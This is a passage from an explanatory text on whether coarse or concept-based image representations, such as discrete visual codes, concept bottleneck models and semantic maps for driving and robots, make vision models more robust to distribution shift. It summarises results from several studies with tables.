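A model with a coarse description may do well after a shift simply because it is a better model. Networks that are more accurate on familiar images are usually more accurate on unfamiliar ones too. *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (Mao, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reports results that illustrate this for three sizes of vision transformer, all of which take pixels as input.

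| Network size | ImageNet test images | Newly collected photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 58.8% | 46.9% | 10.8% |
| Small | 75.2% | 63.0% | 23.3% |
| Base | 78.7% | 67.3% | 28.6% |

The largest network was more than twice as accurate on sketches as the smallest, though both took the same kind of input. A fair test of coarse descriptions therefore compares models that are about equally accurate before the shift. The evidence for coarse descriptions is even stronger if the model that uses them is less accurate before the shift and more accurate after it.

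### Images as strings of visual words

Mao and colleagues ran one of the best-controlled tests. Their encoder replaces each 16-by-16-pixel patch with the closest of 1,024 entries in a learned codebook. They trained it without labels, by having a second network rebuild the image from those entries. The rebuilt images keep the outlines of objects but contain invented textures, for instance in a cat's eye.

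An image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 codes of 10 bits each, or 1,960 bits instead of 1,204,224 for the raw pixels. There are still about 10⁵⁹⁰ possible strings of codes, and a training set covers almost none of them, so better coverage cannot explain any benefit from using codes instead of pixels.

The table compares Base-size networks trained on pixels, on codes, and on both. All figures are accuracies except the last row, which is an error score.

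| Test | Pixels | Codes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet test images | 78.7% | 78.7% | 79.5% |
| Art and cartoons | 38.2% | 48.8% | 44.8% |
| Sketches | 28.6% | 39.1% | 34.6% |
| Photographs restyled as paintings | 10.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Objects with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints | 28.7% | 30.3% | 30.6% |
| Newly collected photographs | 67.3% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| Photographs that often fool classifiers | 16.9% | 14.8% | 17.2% |
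| Corruptions (lower is better) | 53.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 |

The networks trained on pixels and on codes were equally accurate on ImageNet, so overall quality does not explain why their results differed on other images. Training on codes alone helped greatly when texture changed but shape stayed the same. It did slightly worse than training on pixels for corruptions and difficult photographs. With the Small network, codes lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.2% to 72.4% but raised accuracy on sketches from 23.3% to 31.2%.

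Two further experiments help explain the gain. When the researchers replaced the codes with ordinary continuous features from a convolutional network, the benefit disappeared, so adding another network is not enough to produce the gain. They also removed information about each patch's position in the image. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 2 points, to 76.5%, for the network that used pixels alone, but by 23 points, to 56.3%, for the network that used pixels and codes. A single code carries little information, so the network has to rely on how the codes are arranged.

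The results for codes were less favourable when the researchers first trained the networks on a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, and used larger images. The gain from codes on sketches shrank from 10.5 points to 6.9. On the difficult photographs, codes alone reduced accuracy from 46.6% to 36.6%. This would fit the idea that discarding detail helps most when training images are scarce, but the change in image size makes the comparison inexact.

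None of these tests includes an attack. Mao and colleagues describe the codes as unaffected by small changes, but this is true only until a change brings the encoder's output closer to a different codebook entry. The code then changes completely, just as a rounded colour value jumps to the next level.

### Birds on new backgrounds

A concept bottleneck model describes an image with features that people have named. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained such models on CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The encoder predicts 112 yes-or-no features, such as whether the wings are black, and a simple classifier identifies the species from these predictions alone.

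To test the models under shift, the researchers cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background. They gave each species its own kind of background in training and reassigned the backgrounds for the test, so robins might always appear against the sky in training but on grass in the test. The table's first column gives error rates for models trained on the original photographs, and the second gives error rates for separate models trained on the pasted pictures.

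| Model | Original photographs | Reassigned backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Bottleneck, both parts trained together | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Bottleneck, encoder trained first | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained separately | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck models did worse on the original photographs but much better on the reassigned backgrounds, so their advantage did not come from higher general accuracy. Koh and colleagues attribute this advantage to many species sharing each feature. Black wings appear against many kinds of background in training, so the background is a weak predictor of wing colour, although it predicts the species perfectly.

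The bottleneck models still got nearly half of the birds wrong. Their encoders got about 7% of the features wrong on the reassigned backgrounds, or roughly eight per bird, compared with about 3%, or four per bird, for the models trained and tested on the original photographs.

The main comparison also lacks a useful control. On the original photographs, the researchers tested a network that learned to predict the features as a side task but did not have to base its answer on them. Its error rate was 16.2%, lower than any bottleneck model's. Without results for this network on the reassigned backgrounds, we cannot tell how much of the benefit came from the bottleneck and how much from the extra labels. Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary set of concepts would not make a model more robust.

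### Fewer concepts than pixels

Koh and colleagues also analysed a case in which replacing many inputs with a few concepts does reduce error. Both steps are linear regressions, from d inputs to k concepts and from the concepts to a numerical target. They compared the bottleneck with a direct regression from inputs to target by the excess error, meaning the error above the lowest achievable. With a very large number of training examples, the bottleneck's excess error divided by that of the direct regression is at most

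((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_Y² is the variance of the noise in the target and σ_C² that of the noise in the concepts.

With 112 concepts and 150,528 inputs, k/d is about 0.0007. If the noise in the concepts has a tenth of the variance of the noise in the target, the bottleneck has at most 9% of the excess error of direct regression. If the two variances are equal, the limit is 50%, and if the concept noise has ten times the variance, it is 91%. The encoder still has to learn from all 150,528 inputs, but its labels are cleaner. Only the small second step is fitted to the noisy target.

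A low-dimensional description can reduce the amount of training data needed, but this advantage concerns ordinary accuracy and requires clean concept labels. It also varied between datasets. On knee X-rays, where the concepts were ten clinical findings such as bone spurs, a concept bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as a standard network trained on all of it. On bird photographs, only the jointly trained bottleneck beat the standard network when data were scarce, and the difference was small.

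### Concepts that do not mean what their names say

The bird labels make it hard to know what the encoder has learned. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) notes that the usual version of the dataset gives every photograph of a species the same feature labels, chosen by majority vote. A photograph that hides the bird's belly still has a label for belly colour. An encoder can therefore score well by recognising the species and reproducing its standard list, without finding each feature in the picture. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) traced predictions back to parts of the image and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

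This kind of bottleneck can also carry far more information than the label requires. Naming one of 200 species takes less than 8 bits, but 112 yes-or-no answers can carry 112 bits. Many models pass on a continuous score for each feature, which can carry even more, so the scores can also include image details that are not among the named features.

Koh and colleagues found a sign of this in the knee X-rays. They trained one model with very little emphasis on predicting the clinical findings correctly. When they replaced its predicted findings with the true ones, its error rose slightly. The second part of the model had evidently learned to use the scores in a way that did not match the findings they were named after.

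A model can name a concept correctly and still be wrong to rely on it. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tested two kinds of bottleneck model on Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land. Both relied on background concepts such as water. Retraining them with only bird-related concepts improved results for the two worst-performing combinations of bird and background by 0.06 to 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting the weights on background concepts without retraining improved results for land birds over water by 0.40 but lowered them for water birds over water by 0.53.

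Enouen and Galhotra, in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, find the same risk when developers have a large pretrained model suggest the concepts to save on labelling. In their method, people or an automated reviewer remove the misleading concepts, and the model is then retrained. This improved accuracy on the worst-performing group in four datasets, including one of skin images. An advantage of named concepts is therefore that developers can find and remove a misleading one, which is much harder with pixels.

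Without such a correction, a concept layer does not reliably make a network more robust. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with a concept-based version on bird photographs and on RIVAL-10, a ten-class dataset. The tests changed the images' geometry and meaningful features. The concept layer changed which alterations the network was sensitive to, but did not make it more robust overall.

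### Maps for driving

Robots and cars are a different test because a mistake early in a trip changes every image that follows. In *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019) trained programs to drive in a realistic video game by imitating the game's autopilot. Some programs received only the camera image, while others also received maps of depth, object types, motion and surface colour. The researchers trained the programs on 100 tracks and tested them on 40 in other areas.

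On training tracks, the programs with and without maps succeeded on 94% to 100% of trips. On new tracks, perfect maps from the game engine roughly doubled the success rate. Maps that a small network predicted from the image also helped significantly. A program with the same network design but no training to predict maps needed about ten times as much driving data to match the one with predicted maps. Depth and object maps helped most.

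Performance on the training tracks was nearly equal with and without the maps, so the maps improved generalisation rather than the ability to learn the task. They made useful facts, such as the distance to an obstacle, easy for the program to use. A smaller input cannot explain the improvement, because Zhou and colleagues added the maps to the image, which increased the number of input values.

In *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction*, Müller, Koltun and colleagues (2018) trained a network to steer in a simulator, giving it only a map of road and not-road instead of the camera image. They then used it to drive a real one-fifth-scale truck without further training. It reached the end of the street on 9 of 11 trips of 10 to 50 metres, and on all 11 when its training had included artificially varied images. The best network that drove from camera images reached the end on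 3 trips.

Eleven trips are few, but the difference is large. Part of it comes from the encoder's training data rather than the coarse map. The researchers trained the encoder on Cityscapes, a collection of real street photographs from dozens of cities, whereas the image-based networks learned only from the simulator.

A separate test shows how much this experience matters. The researchers scored road maps by the overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 100 is perfect. An encoder trained in the simulator scored 97.5 there but 56.7 on real images. The one trained on Cityscapes scored 92.2 in the simulator and 87.4 on real images. A coarse map moves the problem of unfamiliar images from the driving network to the encoder. Developers still have to solve it there, but this is often easier because collections of labelled street photographs already exist.

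### Maps for robots

Chen, Sax and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Policies via Mid-Level Visual Representations*, gave a simulated robot arm internal features from networks trained for standard vision tasks, such as dividing an image into regions or estimating which way each surface faces. A pixel-based robot received 12,288 numbers per image, and the others received 2,048. In one task, the arm had to reach a marked point, and the test used new colours for the table, floor and background. For the last two columns, the researchers had also varied the colours during training.

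| Input | Fixed colours: training | Fixed colours: test | Varied colours: training | Varied colours: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 4% | 70% | 20% |
| Image regions | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Surface directions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With fixed colours, all three robots mastered the training task, so the difference in the test again comes from how well they generalised. Chen and colleagues propose that a good description helps by making training and test images look more alike. The direction of a surface does not depend on its colour, so new colours leave the description almost unchanged.

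The same study gives evidence that a small description is not enough. When the robot had to pick up objects of varied shapes, the researchers gave one version the exact positions of the robot's joints, the target and the object, and the coordinates of the object's surface. It succeeded in only 2% of training attempts, while the version with surface directions succeeded in 96%, and with 90% of unseen objects. The exact description contained the necessary facts, but in a form the robot could not easily learn to use. Chen and colleagues also found that features trained to describe images as compactly as possible tend to be extremely sensitive to tiny shifts.

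In a test with real robots, the researchers trained navigation programs in one simulated building and ran them in two real ones. Over 594 runs, programs with the best features completed about 70% of their trips and pixel-based ones about 40%. The pixel-based programs did no better than programs that received no image. As with the truck, the encoders that produced the features had learned from many indoor scenes that the pixel-based programs had never received. The best features also depended on the task, so developers cannot choose one set for all tasks.

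### Combining several descriptions

Developers rarely know in advance which shift will affect a model. Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, therefore used several versions of each image at once. They made these with fixed filters that extract edges, remove colour, blur or sharpen, and trained a separate network on each version. In tasks such as estimating surface directions, blurred versions helped most with noise and sharpened ones with altered contrast. This agrees with the trade-off between noise and fog that Yin and colleagues found.

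For ImageNet photographs, the researchers averaged the answers of eight networks. The corruption score in the table is relative to AlexNet, whose score is 100.

| Model | Error on unaltered images | Corruption score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 24.4% | 76.2 |
| Eight networks, all trained on the original images | 21.5% | 70.4 |
| Eight networks trained on different versions | 21.6% | 67.9 |

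The two groups of eight networks were equally accurate on unaltered images, so the last 2.6 points are a fair measure of what the different versions added. Just using eight networks added more than twice as much.

Different versions also offered some protection against attacks, though far less than adversarial training. When an attack could change each colour value by up to 8 steps, the error in estimating surface directions was 13.0 for a single network, 13.4 for an ordinary group, 10.4 for the group with different versions and 5.5 for an adversarially trained network. Yeo and colleagues suggest that different versions help because it is hard for one change to fool all the networks at once.

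### Training networks to use shape

Developers can also encourage a network to rely on shape while still giving it pixels. Geirhos and co-authors, who reported that ImageNet networks favour texture, trained networks on photographs repainted in the styles of various artists, which keeps outlines but scrambles texture. These networks relied more on shape and were more robust to image corruptions, and many researchers concluded that the reliance on shape caused the robustness.

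Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this conclusion in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* by training networks on pictures that separate the two effects. They used 20 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-18. One network trained only on photographs. Each of the others trained first on one kind of altered picture, then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. They measured reliance on shape by counting the networks' answers to 100 of Geirhos and co-authors' pictures with conflicting shape and texture. All the networks classified about 87% of unaltered photographs correctly.

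| Kind of training picture | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge drawings, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with repainted edge drawings | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

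Training on edge drawings made the network rely more on shape than training on repainted photographs did, but left it slightly less robust than ordinary training did. The most robust network gave only 22 shape answers. Across these six networks, shape answers and accuracy under corruption were almost uncorrelated (about −0.04).

Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles made networks robust and that reliance on shape was a by-product. Repainting photographs in the styles of other photographs worked almost as well as using paintings, so the styles did not need to be unusual. The results of Mao and colleagues fit this conclusion. Their codes made a network better at recognising sketches, where shape is the main evidence, but slightly worse on corrupted images.

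Another experiment suggests that ordinary networks already contain robust features. The researchers took the network trained on ordinary photographs and used corrupted images to adjust only the scale and offset of the signals in its normalisation layers. Its accuracy on blurred images rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. The network's filters had not changed, so it must already have computed features that survive blur and given them too little weight. The adjustment is not a practical defence, because it used the same corruption as the test.

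### When the answer lies in a small detail

A learned description can keep a small detail that shrinking the image would destroy. A model for knee X-rays, for example, represents "bone spur present" as a single number, though the spur may occupy only a few pixels. But someone has to know in advance that the detail matters and label it, and the encoder needs a sharp image to find it. If noise or an attack hides the spur, the model can predict that concept incorrectly, and that one error can change the diagnosis.

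A coarse description leaves out any detail that its designers didn't choose to include. Müller and colleagues note that their road map omits lane markings, traffic signs, traffic lights, pedestrians and other vehicles. The map was good enough for following a street, but relying on it in traffic would be unsafe, no matter how reliably the encoder produced it.

Descriptions of object parts are a possible compromise. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies how a system can recognise that an image belongs to none of its known classes. Features of the whole image can miss the difference between a basket and a bucket, which may lie mainly in the texture of the body. Features of small patches capture the texture but also pick up noise and background. The method averages the features within each part, such as the body or the handle, and checks whether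 the parts fit together as they do in known objects. In a test with similar bird species, the system accepted unfamiliar birds as familiar about 55% less often with this method.
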